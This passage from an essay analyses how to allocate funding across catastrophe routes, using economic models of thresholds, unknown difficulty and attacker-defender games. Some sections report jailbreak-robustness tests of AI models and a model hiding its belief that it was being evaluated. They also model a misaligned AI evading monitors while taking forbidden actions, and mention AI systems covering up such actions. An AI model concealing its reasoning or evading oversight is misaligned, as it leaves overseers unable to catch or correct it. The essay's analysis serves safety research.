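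Small catastrophes can have the same effect if there are enough of them. Suppose society would pay 2 percent of its consumption to avert each of a large number of identical threats, and averting each costs 1.5 percent. Averting any one threat passes a cost-benefit test, yet society should avert only about 17. That figure assumes the same risk aversion as the two-period example. If people are more risk-averse, so that each further loss of consumption hurts them more, the number falls to as low as six.

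Martin and Pindyck also apply the model to seven threats, using rough estimates of their likelihood, damage and cost. At the lower of two levels of risk aversion, society should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. At the higher level, it should avert the climate catastrophe but no longer avert bioterrorism or storms. The climate catastrophe is the rarest of the seven but has the largest expected impact, so it matters more to people who are more averse to large losses. Martin and Pindyck call their estimates speculative, and the result is more useful as evidence that the ranking changes easily than as a guide to which threats matter.

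### What partial reduction changes

In these examples, society either averts a catastrophe entirely or does nothing about it. To allow for partial reduction, Martin and Pindyck split a catastrophe into types. A virus might come from goats or chimps, and society could pay for research on one, the other or both. Averting half of a catastrophe's occurrences brings half the benefit b of averting them all, but society would pay more than half as much for it, because the first sacrifice hurts less than the second.

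Allowing partial reduction can also change which catastrophe should take priority. In one of their examples, catastrophe 1 has b = 8 and k = 0.4, and catastrophe 2 has b = 36 and k = 4. If society must avert each one fully or not at all, it should avert only catastrophe 2, which gives V = 7.4, versus 6.4 for catastrophe 1. If society can instead reduce each risk by any amount, and reducing it in steps costs as much as reducing it all at once, it should avert catastrophe 1 fully and reduce the likelihood of catastrophe 2 by 37 percent, which gives V = 8.8.

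This closely resembles the problem with routes A and C. Route C is better value per unit, but the funder spends the whole budget on A when routes are indivisible. If routes were divisible, the funder would block C fully and A partly. In both models, a project that is better value for money can go unfunded solely because society can't buy part of the other one.

The models differ in how the benefits combine. The logarithm of V is

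ln V = ln(1 + sum of the b's) − sum of the ln(1 + k)'s

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the benefits share one logarithm, so each new one adds less than it would alone. With a survival product, each route has its own logarithm, −ln(1 − q), and blocking it adds the same amount to ln S whatever else the funder blocks. Its contribution to the survival probability S rises as other routes are blocked, as it did with identical routes. Blocking A adds 0.252 if B and C are open, and 0.6 if they are blocked. A project that is not worth doing alone can therefore become worth doing as others go ahead, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's model the change can only go the other way.

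### Catastrophes that kill

Martin and Pindyck (2017) add deaths to their model in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*. They consider one catastrophe that lowers everyone's consumption and another that kills part of the population but leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged.

They treat death as a very large fall in consumption. To decide how large, they use the *value of a statistical life*, a measure based on what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Most studies put it at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, and they use 7. At the same level of risk aversion as in the two-period example, dying is then as bad as losing 88 percent of one's consumption. An event that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 26 percent.

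Their main example compares nuclear terrorism, which is assumed to cause only economic damage, with a virus that kills 5 percent of the population on average. Averting either one costs 5 percent of consumption. Welfare is −77.8 if society averts neither, −69.4 if it averts only nuclear terrorism, −60.2 if it averts only the virus, and −55.4 if it averts both.

Averting both the virus and nuclear terrorism is best in most of the cases considered. But with higher risk aversion, averting only the virus is better if the population isn't growing, and averting only nuclear terrorism is better if a life is worth just three times lifetime consumption. Deaths divide the population into groups with different levels of consumption, so the formula for V no longer applies and welfare is calculated separately for each policy.

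Although averting both is usually best, each threat still makes averting the other more valuable. Society would give up 15.3 percent of its consumption to avert nuclear terrorism while the virus remains a threat, but only 12.5 percent if there were no virus. With a survival product, by contrast, other dangers lower the value of blocking a route.

The difference arises because the model treats the dead as if they were living on an eighth of normal consumption, where any further percentage loss does eight times as much harm. The more people the virus kills, the more harm an economic collapse appears to do. If the model counted only the living, the same equations and numbers would give 11.9 percent with the virus and 12.5 percent without it. The virus would then make averting nuclear terrorism slightly less valuable, because fewer people would be alive to benefit.

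In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, a revised version of that work, Martin and Pindyck (2020) defend letting the welfare of the dead depend on consumption, partly because people leave bequests. This is reasonable for a pandemic that kills one person in twenty. But human extinction leaves no heirs, and no one to benefit from protecting the economy. The case for averting fewer catastrophes therefore doesn't apply to routes that end in extinction.

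## Unknown thresholds and the evidence on returns to AI safety work

The knapsack calculation requires a threshold for every route, and nobody knows them. A funder who thinks a route takes 10 units to block might find that it takes 3, or 200. A small grant is therefore no longer certain to fail, and this alone can reverse the case for concentrating.

### Spreading when the threshold is unknown

Suppose two independent routes each have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and blocking either one takes exactly 1 unit of funding. A funder with a budget of 1 unit should spend it all on blocking one route, which gives a survival probability of 0.5. An even split blocks neither and gives 0.25.

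Now suppose the two thresholds are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The average threshold is still 1, but half a unit now has a 25 percent chance of blocking a route, and a whole unit has a 50 percent chance. Funding one route gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, while an even split gives 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.391.

Each route still has a sharp threshold, but the chance of reaching it now rises linearly with effort. Expected returns are therefore constant, so an even split is again at least as good as concentrating. In this example, the even split is better by q²/16, a small margin at any firing probability.

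The margin grows if both routes have the same unknown threshold, perhaps because both depend on the same unsolved technical problem. An even split then blocks both routes or neither, which raises the survival probability to 0.4375.

| Plan | Chance of blocking neither | Chance of blocking one | Chance of blocking both | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on one route | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 |
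| Even split, separate thresholds | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.391 |
| Even split, shared threshold | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Each of these plans blocks half a route on average. They differ only in how often they block both routes, which matters because blocking the first route adds 0.25 to the survival probability and blocking the second adds another 0.5.

Finding out where the thresholds are before dividing the money would also help. A funder who knew them could give each route exactly what it needs, or skip a route that costs too much, and the survival probability would rise to 0.5 whether the thresholds were separate or shared. That knowledge is worth as much as increasing the budget by about two thirds if the thresholds are separate, or by about a third if they are shared.

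### A known minimum effort

These results rely on the assumption that the threshold could be close to zero, which is unrealistic for work that needs staff and equipment before it can start.

Suppose each threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so the average is still 1. Half a unit now never blocks a route, so the even split falls back to 0.25, while funding one route still gives 0.375. The blocking curve is roughly S-shaped: flat up to 0.5, rising in a straight line to 1.5, then flat again. As with other S-shaped curves, the best split depends on the budget. With 2 units, the even split does better, giving 0.56 compared with 0.5 for funding only one route.

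If the average threshold stays at 1, concentrating effort becomes better than splitting it evenly once the minimum threshold exceeds about 0.09 with separate thresholds, or 0.25 with a shared threshold. So uncertainty about a threshold favors an even split only if the funder thinks a very small effort might be enough to reach it.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

A range from 0 to 2 is narrow given how little people know about the difficulty of hard research problems. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers much wider uncertainty and argues that it leads to roughly logarithmic returns.

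Cotton-Barratt also assumes a threshold, where a problem of difficulty D is completely solved once people have spent D on it and not solved at all before then. The argument covers one-off problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. It doesn't cover problems like giving every child a laptop, which is a known task repeated many times, so someone could estimate its cost fairly well.

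As a rough test of how ignorant we have to be, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the true value. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the effort by ten, such beliefs form a wide and fairly smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat box. If the smallest plausible difficulty is a and the largest is b, the chance of success by the time effort reaches x is

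F(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

for x between a and b. If a is 1 and b is 10,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. (To pass the 30 percent test, the box has to span a factor of at least 2,150 or so.) The next unit of effort adds a chance of 1/(x ln(b/a)), so it is worth half as much on a problem that has already had twice the effort.

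These are diminishing returns, and they favor spreading effort across routes. Suppose two routes each have a 50 percent chance of firing, their thresholds are separate, and both fit this box. With a budget of 100, an even split gives a survival probability of 0.51, compared with 0.375 for putting it all into one route.

But the formula gives diminishing returns only above a. Effort below a achieves nothing, so the full curve is also S-shaped. The efficient funding level for this box is about 2.6 times a at a 50 percent firing probability, and it never exceeds 2.72 times a for any firing probability or box width. A funder who can give every route about three times the smallest amount that might plausibly work should therefore split the money evenly. With a budget of only 2 in the example, funding one route is slightly better, 0.27 against 0.25.

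Cotton-Barratt gives two cases in which the approximation fails. In one, a problem of unknown difficulty includes a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units, so no total below 1,000 can succeed, as with a known minimum. In the other, a slow but dependable method would work but requires 100,000 units, and it is uncertain whether a faster one exists. Returns are then roughly logarithmic at first but jump near 100,000, where finishing a route would bring unusually high returns per unit.

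Some problems may also be impossible to solve. In a comment under the post, Cotton-Barratt says that if a problem has probability p of being solvable, working on it is worth p times what it would otherwise be. In the route model, this possibility limits how high the survival probability can go. If two routes each have a 50 percent chance of firing and a 20 percent chance of being impossible to block, no budget can raise the survival probability above 0.81.

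Someone who works without success learns that the problem is harder than the lowest guesses. With the box from 1 to 10,000, after 100 units of failed effort the next unit has a 0.22 percent chance of success, twice the original estimate for that unit, because half the box has been eliminated. A Pareto distribution, which Cotton-Barratt describes as the natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem, gives a chance of α/x after x units of failed effort, where α is a constant. Under both formulas, the chance of success is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent. But both assume that failure is evidence only about the problem's difficulty. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who brainstorms approaches, where a failure may mean that the problem is hard or only that the idea was bad.

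Logarithmic returns are assumed here, not observed. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows another way to derive them. Effective altruists often describe a problem's tractability as the share of it solved for each proportional increase in resources. If tractability stays constant as resources grow, progress must be logarithmic, but assuming constant tractability is the same as assuming logarithmic returns. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt replied that the post wasn't really defending that distribution, and left real examples to later posts.

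*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* assumes logarithmic returns and argues that problems rarely differ in tractability by a factor of 100. It allows for exceptions, including problems whose returns are far from logarithmic and problems that nobody has a feasible plan for tackling. Some routes to AI catastrophe could plausibly be in the second group.

### What computer security adds

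Economists have studied returns to protection for longer in computer security than in AI safety. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, build on a model by Gordon and Loeb in which a firm pays to lower the chance of a breach. For two families of curves, Gordon and Loeb proved that the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it expects without protection. Later work extended the rule to every case where the logarithm of the breach probability is convex. (That condition applies to the chance of failure, not the pass probability, and it implies diminishing returns to protection.)

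Hausken, whose work Ebel and Mitra summarize, compared four shapes of returns: diminishing, increasing then diminishing, increasing throughout, and constant. The 37 percent rule can fail under any of them, and the best policy depends on the shape. To see the differences, suppose one unit of spending prevents a breach for certain, and the firm minimizes its spending plus its expected loss. The table gives the best spending for three levels of expected loss without protection.

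| Returns | Expected loss 0.5 | Expected loss 0.95 | Expected loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing, F = √x | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| S-shaped, F = 3x² − 2x³ | 0 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Convex, F = x² | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Constant, F = x | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With this square-root curve, even a small risk justifies some spending. With S-shaped returns, the firm should spend nothing until the expected loss reaches about 0.89, at which point spending should jump to 0.75 and then increase gradually. With convex or constant returns, it should spend everything or nothing. Hausken found the same jumps. The firm has no fixed budget to divide and only one system to protect, so the shape of returns can justify ignoring a risk even when no other risk competes for the money.

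Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who sees the defenses and then decides how many times to try. Each attempt costs money and has the same chance of success, and one success is enough. If the chance per attempt is low enough, attacking isn't worth the money and the attacker makes no attempts. Ebel and Mitra call the defensive spending needed to achieve this the "Price of Deterrence".

This can turn diminishing returns into convex ones. Suppose a break-in is worth 10 to the attacker, each attempt costs 1, and an attempt has a 75 percent chance of success against an undefended system. Each unit of defense cuts that chance by a quarter, following one of the curves Ebel and Mitra take from Gordon and Loeb. Ebel and Mitra's formulas give the following results.

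| Defense effort | Chance that one attempt fails | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance that the whole campaign fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first two units of defense give the most protection against a single attempt but the least against the whole campaign, because the attacker responds by trying more often. Attacks stop at about 7.2 units. On Ebel and Mitra's other curve, where the first units lower the chance of a breach faster, protection rises almost linearly until attacks stop at 6.9 units.

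For routes that involve human attackers, this is a reason to expect convex returns even when each added safeguard does less than the one before. It applies best to criminals who want money. No price would deter a group that wants to cause a catastrophe and places no limit on its spending.

### How long it takes to defeat a model's safeguards

The best numbers on AI safeguards come from attempts to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests on two leading models released six months apart. Government testers searched each model for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in this case requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every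 system it has tested.

It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. So more effort does strengthen safeguards, but this shows only that the blocking curve slopes upward. To know whether returns are convex, we would need to know how much each company spent. Expert time grew far faster than spending if the second company spent twice as much as the first, but more slowly if it spent 100 times as much.

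Expert time is also not a probability of blocking a route. The same improvement could mean almost anything, depending on how persistent real attackers are:

- If every attacker gives up after an hour, safeguards that take 7 hours to defeat stop all of them and safeguards that take 10 minutes stop none, which looks like a threshold.
- If every attacker keeps going for a week, the improvement stops nobody.
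- If attackers' patience varies from one minute to 1,000 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the improvement raises the share stopped from 21 to 55 percent. Adding the same amount again would take another 40-fold increase, to nearly 300 hours.

In the last case, safeguards have to improve by ever larger amounts to stop the same share of attackers. Returns to spending would then diminish unless each extra dollar bought more hours than the last. Real attackers are also usually less skilled than the institute's testers, who expect a novice would need far longer.

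*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures cost instead of time. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, the lowest of the four, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

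Every weakness the test found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. This suggests diminishing returns for a company that starts from behind, since its first efforts can copy existing defenses and should achieve a lot. For the best-defended models, the test produced only a lower limit, so the figures don't show how much another dollar spent on defense would help.

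The same results suggest a threshold if we measure effort by the number of models protected. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If an attacker can reach all four models and any one of them is enough, the route stays open until all four are protected. A single company may therefore face diminishing returns while a funder trying to protect the whole industry faces a threshold.

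None of these figures measures the chance of a catastrophe. FAR.AI notes that its prices reflect how hard an attack is to find with its tools rather than what anyone would pay for one, and that a skilled attacker could do much better. The institute notes that a model's compliance with a harmful request doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. Test results also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute later developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

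The tests show that some developers already concentrate their effort. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that safeguards took 5 hours to defeat for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute explains that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one category of request, so a system can have strong protection in one category and almost none in another. The developers may have good reasons to concentrate, since a pathogen could kill far more people than most other kinds of misuse. But their choice is not evidence of convex returns, because a more dangerous route deserves more effort under diminishing returns too.

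### Defenses that stop one class of attacker

Security specialists often describe defenses by which attackers they would stop. A lock on a server room might stop an opportunist but not an intelligence agency, and measures to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can be described the same way. Anthropic applies this thinking to misuse safeguards in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Its existing tests relied partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted an internal system that could find at least as many jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants combined, so that it could eventually stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. It completed that goal in October 2026.

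Defining protection this way suggests that returns to spending rise in steps, because spending that falls just short of stopping a class of attacker achieves little against that class. The size of each step, and so the overall shape of the returns, depends on how much of the danger comes from each class.

Suppose there are two catastrophe routes, each with a 50 percent chance of firing. On each route, it takes 1 unit of effort to stop amateurs, 3 to stop amateurs and organized groups, and 10 to stop states as well. The total budget is 10 units.

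| Share of danger from amateurs, groups and states | Even split | Everything on one route |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The costs are the same in both rows. If most of the danger comes from amateurs, returns diminish over the staircase as a whole and the even split does much better. If most of it comes from states, almost all the benefit comes at the last step and it is better to finish one route. A list of security levels doesn't show how much of the danger comes from each class of attacker, or how wide the steps are, since it doesn't include the cost of each level. Real defenders may also stop some members of a class and not others, which would make returns rise more gradually at each step.

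### Partial tools for understanding models

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a neural network. It would have a threshold if safety teams could use an explanation of a model only once it was complete, but recent changes of plan suggest that the explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Over the past year, it has moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

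*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial tool that is already useful. One language model turns another model's internal activity into a text description, and a second one tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The tool gave the auditors information they couldn't get by reading the model's answers, even though it doesn't explain how the model works.

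This points toward diminishing returns, or at least away from a high threshold. Monitoring a misaligned AI may also have diminishing returns. Suppose an AI has to take 20 forbidden actions to cause a catastrophe, and people will shut it down if they catch it once. A monitor with a 5 percent chance of catching each action would stop the AI 64 percent of the time. Doubling that chance to 10 percent would raise the figure to 88 percent, and doubling it again would add only 11 points. Early effort helps much more here than in Ebel and Mitra's model, where the attacker needs to succeed only once, because this AI has to avoid being caught all 20 times.

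That calculation assumes the monitor's misses are independent. A monitor that can't recognize one kind of deception will probably miss it all 20 times, and an AI that can evade the monitor once may be able to do so repeatedly. In the worst case, a monitor that catches 5 percent of attempts would have only a 5 percent chance of stopping the AI across all 20. According to Lindsey, the tools that translate internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

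The change of plan is also weak evidence about returns because the team had other reasons for it. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less later. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. These more urgent needs may make partial tools more valuable now, even if a complete explanation would still be worth far more. A team's choice of projects also reflects its judgment about what will work rather than a measurement of how the chance of catastrophe falls as spending rises.

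The threshold for a complete explanation may also be lower than these teams thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. Understanding individual neurons falls short of understanding a whole network, but a field that can misjudge the difficulty of its central problem this badly should have a wide range of estimates for the threshold.

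### The measurement that would help most

A funder doesn't need the whole blocking curve to choose between an even split and full blocking. Suppose there are two identical routes and enough money to block exactly one for certain. Concentrating gives a survival probability of 1 − q. An even split gives each route half the effort it needs, so the comparison depends only on how likely half the effort is to block a route. The even split is better if

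F(half) > (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Firing probability q | Chance of blocking that half the effort must achieve |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 24% |

If q is 0.5, a funder who is sure that half the effort achieves at least 41 percent of full protection can choose the even split without knowing anything else about the curve. The square-root curve easily meets this condition, since half the effort achieves 71 percent of full protection, but a known threshold does not, since half the effort achieves none.

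A developer could get closer to this number than existing tests do. It could build a second version of its safeguards with half the usual budget, then test both versions against attackers with a realistic range of skill and patience. The result would cover only one part of one catastrophe route, and even the full-budget version might not block every attacker. But unlike the published tests, this one would record spending as well as the strength of the safeguards.

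## Linked routes: common causes, shared defences and adversaries who switch

A funder could use tests of one route's safeguards to decide how to divide the money only if the routes were independent, and many probably aren't. AISES's *Discussion of Connections Between Risks*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, calls it a mistake to address each AI risk in isolation, because the risks reinforce each other. For instance, a race between developers could make both accidents and misuse more likely. Links between routes can strengthen the case for either spreading effort or concentrating it.

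### Routes that fire together

Suppose five routes each have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but a single cause triggers them all, so either all five happen or none does. With no safety work, the survival probability is 0.8, compared with 0.328 if the routes were independent. Blocking four or fewer routes leaves it at 0.8, because whenever the blocked routes would have caused a catastrophe, the remaining ones still do. Blocking all five raises it to 1.

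Routes could also have both a common cause and causes of their own. In the third column of the table, the common cause has a 10 percent chance of occurring and each route has an 11 percent chance of firing on its own, so each route's total is still 20 percent.

| Routes blocked | Independent | Partly common cause | Entirely common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0.499 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.632 | 0.800 |
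| 4 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The more the routes have in common, the less a partial program achieves. With a known threshold, concentrating effort still does at least as well as an even split that blocks nothing. But its advantage shrinks from 0.184 to 0.133 to zero as the overlap grows, so a funder with other good uses for the money should turn to them sooner.

Without a threshold, a common cause can reverse the ranking. Suppose two routes each have squared returns (F = x²) and a 50 percent chance of firing, and the total budget is 1.

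| How the routes are linked | Even split | Everything on one route |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them fires | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Independent | 0.391 | 0.500 |
| Both fire or neither does | 0.531 | 0.500 |
| Both fire or neither does, and the work stops both or neither | 0.625 | 0.500 |

The right-hand column never changes because concentrating effort closes one route and leaves the other with a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. An even split leaves both routes partly protected, so it does better when the two routes tend to be safe together.

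If the routes always fire together, concentrating effort no longer benefits from the chance that a neglected route turns out to be harmless. Either the common cause doesn't occur and every plan succeeds, or it does and every route fires. Only the second case matters for the choice of plan, and it is the q = 1 problem, in which the even split is best for any power curve. The even split is therefore best at every firing probability, whereas with independent routes it was best only above 8/9.

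If exactly one of the two routes becomes active, the chance of survival is the average of the two blocking probabilities. The benefits of blocking each route then add up, as they do for separate charity projects, so convex returns again favor concentrating effort on one route.

### General competence as a common cause

The items on Soares's list of things that must go right are linked in this way, since success on one is evidence of general competence. He says that no matter how many problems he lists, they can't push the survival probability below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

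Ten independent requirements, each with an 80 percent chance of being met, gave a survival probability of 11 percent. Suppose instead that humanity is equally likely to be competent, with a 95 percent chance of meeting each requirement, or incompetent, with a 65 percent chance. The average chance for each requirement is still 80 percent, but the survival probability is now 31 percent, nearly all of it from the competent case.

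This correlation changes which work is worth funding. Guaranteeing success on one requirement adds 1.9 percentage points to the survival probability, compared with 2.7 points if the requirements are independent. Raising the chance of competence from 50 to 60 percent adds 5.9 points. A funder who agrees with Soares about the correlation should therefore look for work that would make governments and AI companies more competent in general before choosing among the separate problems. However, nobody knows how much it would cost to raise the chance of competence by ten points, and Soares doubts that even a clear warning would make these institutions competent, citing the US government's response to COVID-19.

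### An attacker who chooses the route

So far we have assumed that chance determines which routes lead to catastrophe. But a terrorist group or a misaligned AI system could choose its route, and might switch to another if it found the first one blocked.

Suppose an attacker appears with probability p and picks one of n routes at random. If that route is open, a catastrophe follows. If it is blocked, the attacker moves to an open route with probability m and otherwise gives up. With k routes blocked, and at least one open,

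P(catastrophe) = p × [(n − k)/n + m × k/n]

The first term is the chance of picking an open route, and the second is the chance of picking a blocked route and then switching. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for p = 0.5 and five routes.

| Routes blocked | Never switches (m = 0) | Switches half the time (m = 0.5) | Always switches (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
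| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker never switches, each blocked route removes the same 10 percentage points of risk. If the attacker switches half the time, each of the first four blocked routes removes 5 points and the fifth removes 30. If the attacker always switches, the strict weakest-link case applies again, and one open route carries as much risk as five.

With squared returns, two routes and a budget of 1, an even split stops more attackers than concentrating on one route when m, the chance that a blocked attacker tries the other route, is above 0.8. If blocked attackers always switch, the even split stops about 6 percent of attackers and concentration stops none. If attackers get only one attempt but can see the defenses and choose the weaker route, the even split stops 25 percent and concentration still stops none.

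### How often do attackers switch?

Terrorism provides the best-known evidence. Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that airport metal detectors reduced skyjackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage attacks and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the switch as one for one. After American airports installed the detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but the total number of incidents didn't, which would put m close to 1.

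CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that reviews research on crime prevention, reports that airport security had no statistically significant effect on hijackings and other terrorism counted together. This doesn't settle whether attackers switched fully to other forms of terrorism, because there could have been a real reduction that was too small to detect.

Card fraud followed a similar pattern when UK banks replaced signatures with PINs (Böhme and Moore, 2010). Fraud in shops fell, but criminals used cloned cards at foreign cash machines and bought more goods without presenting a card. The banks had expected some of this, but not how quickly criminals would change tactics.

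Hijacking and kidnapping need similar people and equipment. Routes to an AI catastrophe may be less alike, and a group that can grow pathogens may not know how to take over a government. Human attackers could therefore have a fairly low m across these routes, while a misaligned AI system with broad abilities would probably have a higher one.

### Defending against chance and against an opponent

The economics of defending targets draws the same distinction. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) assumes that each unit of defense reduces damage by a constant amount. If chance determines where damage occurs, the best plan is to concentrate money on the sites where it achieves the most. Against an adversary, the best plan is to spread the money to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

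For example, suppose a storm would do 10 units of damage at one site or 6 at another, and each unit of money prevents one unit of damage at either. The storm has a 60 percent chance of hitting the second site, and the budget is 6. Spending everything on the second site leaves an expected loss of 4. But an attacker who saw this would attack the first site, for a loss of 10. Against the attacker, the defender should spend 4 units on the first site to make the possible losses equal, then one more on each, so the loss is 5 either way.

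Spreading in this sense can mean unequal shares. With only 3 units, the defender should spend them all on the first site, because the second would still be the less attractive target. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, find that a state unsure of a terrorist's preferences may do best to leave a target undefended, even if it might be attacked. If the state knows the terrorist's preferences, it should put more security at the terrorist's favored target, even if it cares more about the other one. The defender loses the same amount on every route to extinction, so the attacker's preferences matter even more there.

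*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models a defender who must hold every target against an attacker who needs only one. Both sides commit their forces at the same time, and whoever commits more to a target wins it. In the equilibrium the paper constructs for a set of single targets, the defender either gives every target the same amount or defends none of them.

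In their model, the defender sometimes gives up entirely. If there are five targets and success is worth twice as much to the defender as to the attacker, the defender leaves every target undefended 60 percent of the time. If success is worth ten times as much, the defender always defends and the attacker stays away half the time. The second case seems closer to human extinction, since a defender would presumably value preventing it very highly.

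The attacker in this model strikes at most one target, chosen at random. Kovenock, Roberson and Roman Sheremeta tested this prediction experimentally in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, and attackers did this more than 80 percent of the time when the larger force was certain to win. They can choose at random because the defender protects every target equally, so the result doesn't imply that real attackers ignore defenses. If the defender secured only two of five targets and the attacker knew which, the attacker would choose one of the other three.

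### When secrecy favors concentration

An attacker can avoid a blocked route only by knowing which one it is. Bernhardt and Polborn (2010), in *Non-convexities and the gains from concealing defenses from committed terrorists*, consider terrorists who keep attacking until they are defeated. One defeat stops them, so a country that values its targets similarly should hide its defenses and place them at random.

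In their setting, the country can lose some targets and still win. With catastrophe routes, even one loss is unacceptable, but hidden defenses can still help if a failed attempt ends the campaign, either because the authorities catch the attacker or because people shut down the AI system responsible. In the example with squared returns and two routes, secretly blocking one route at random stops half of attackers, while splitting effort evenly stops a quarter. Secrecy can therefore restore the case for concentrating effort on one route. If the attacker can try the other route after failing, the secret block only causes a delay.

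### Learning from attacks

Böhme and Moore model a defender who protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 threats. The attacker knows which attack is cheapest and uses it if it is profitable. The defender can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000 and reveals a weakness, which the defender can then fix.

A defender who knows the attack costs exactly should block 11 threats in advance. At moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to invest should block 12, but one who can respond to attacks should block 9 and wait. Waiting raises the return on security spending from 31 to 53 percent. At the highest uncertainty reported, the defender who can respond blocks 3 threats in advance, and the one with a single chance blocks none.

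Each loss that defenders learn from in this model is 2.5 percent of the asset's value. No one can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, so the single-chance version is the relevant one for extinction. But its conclusion that giving up is best when uncertainty is high shouldn't be applied there, because it depends on losses small enough to tolerate.

### Giving up doesn't always mean a threshold

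An attacker who gives up once a defense is strong enough may create a threshold. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker's response makes returns convex. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) similarly finds that the best defensive investment can jump as a system's initial vulnerability changes.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) reach a different result in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. Their defender pays to find weaknesses in an AI system and to repair it faster after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a weakness, and gives up once the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold.

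Below that level, the chance of avoiding a break-in is

√(discovery rate × repair rate / level needed for deterrence)

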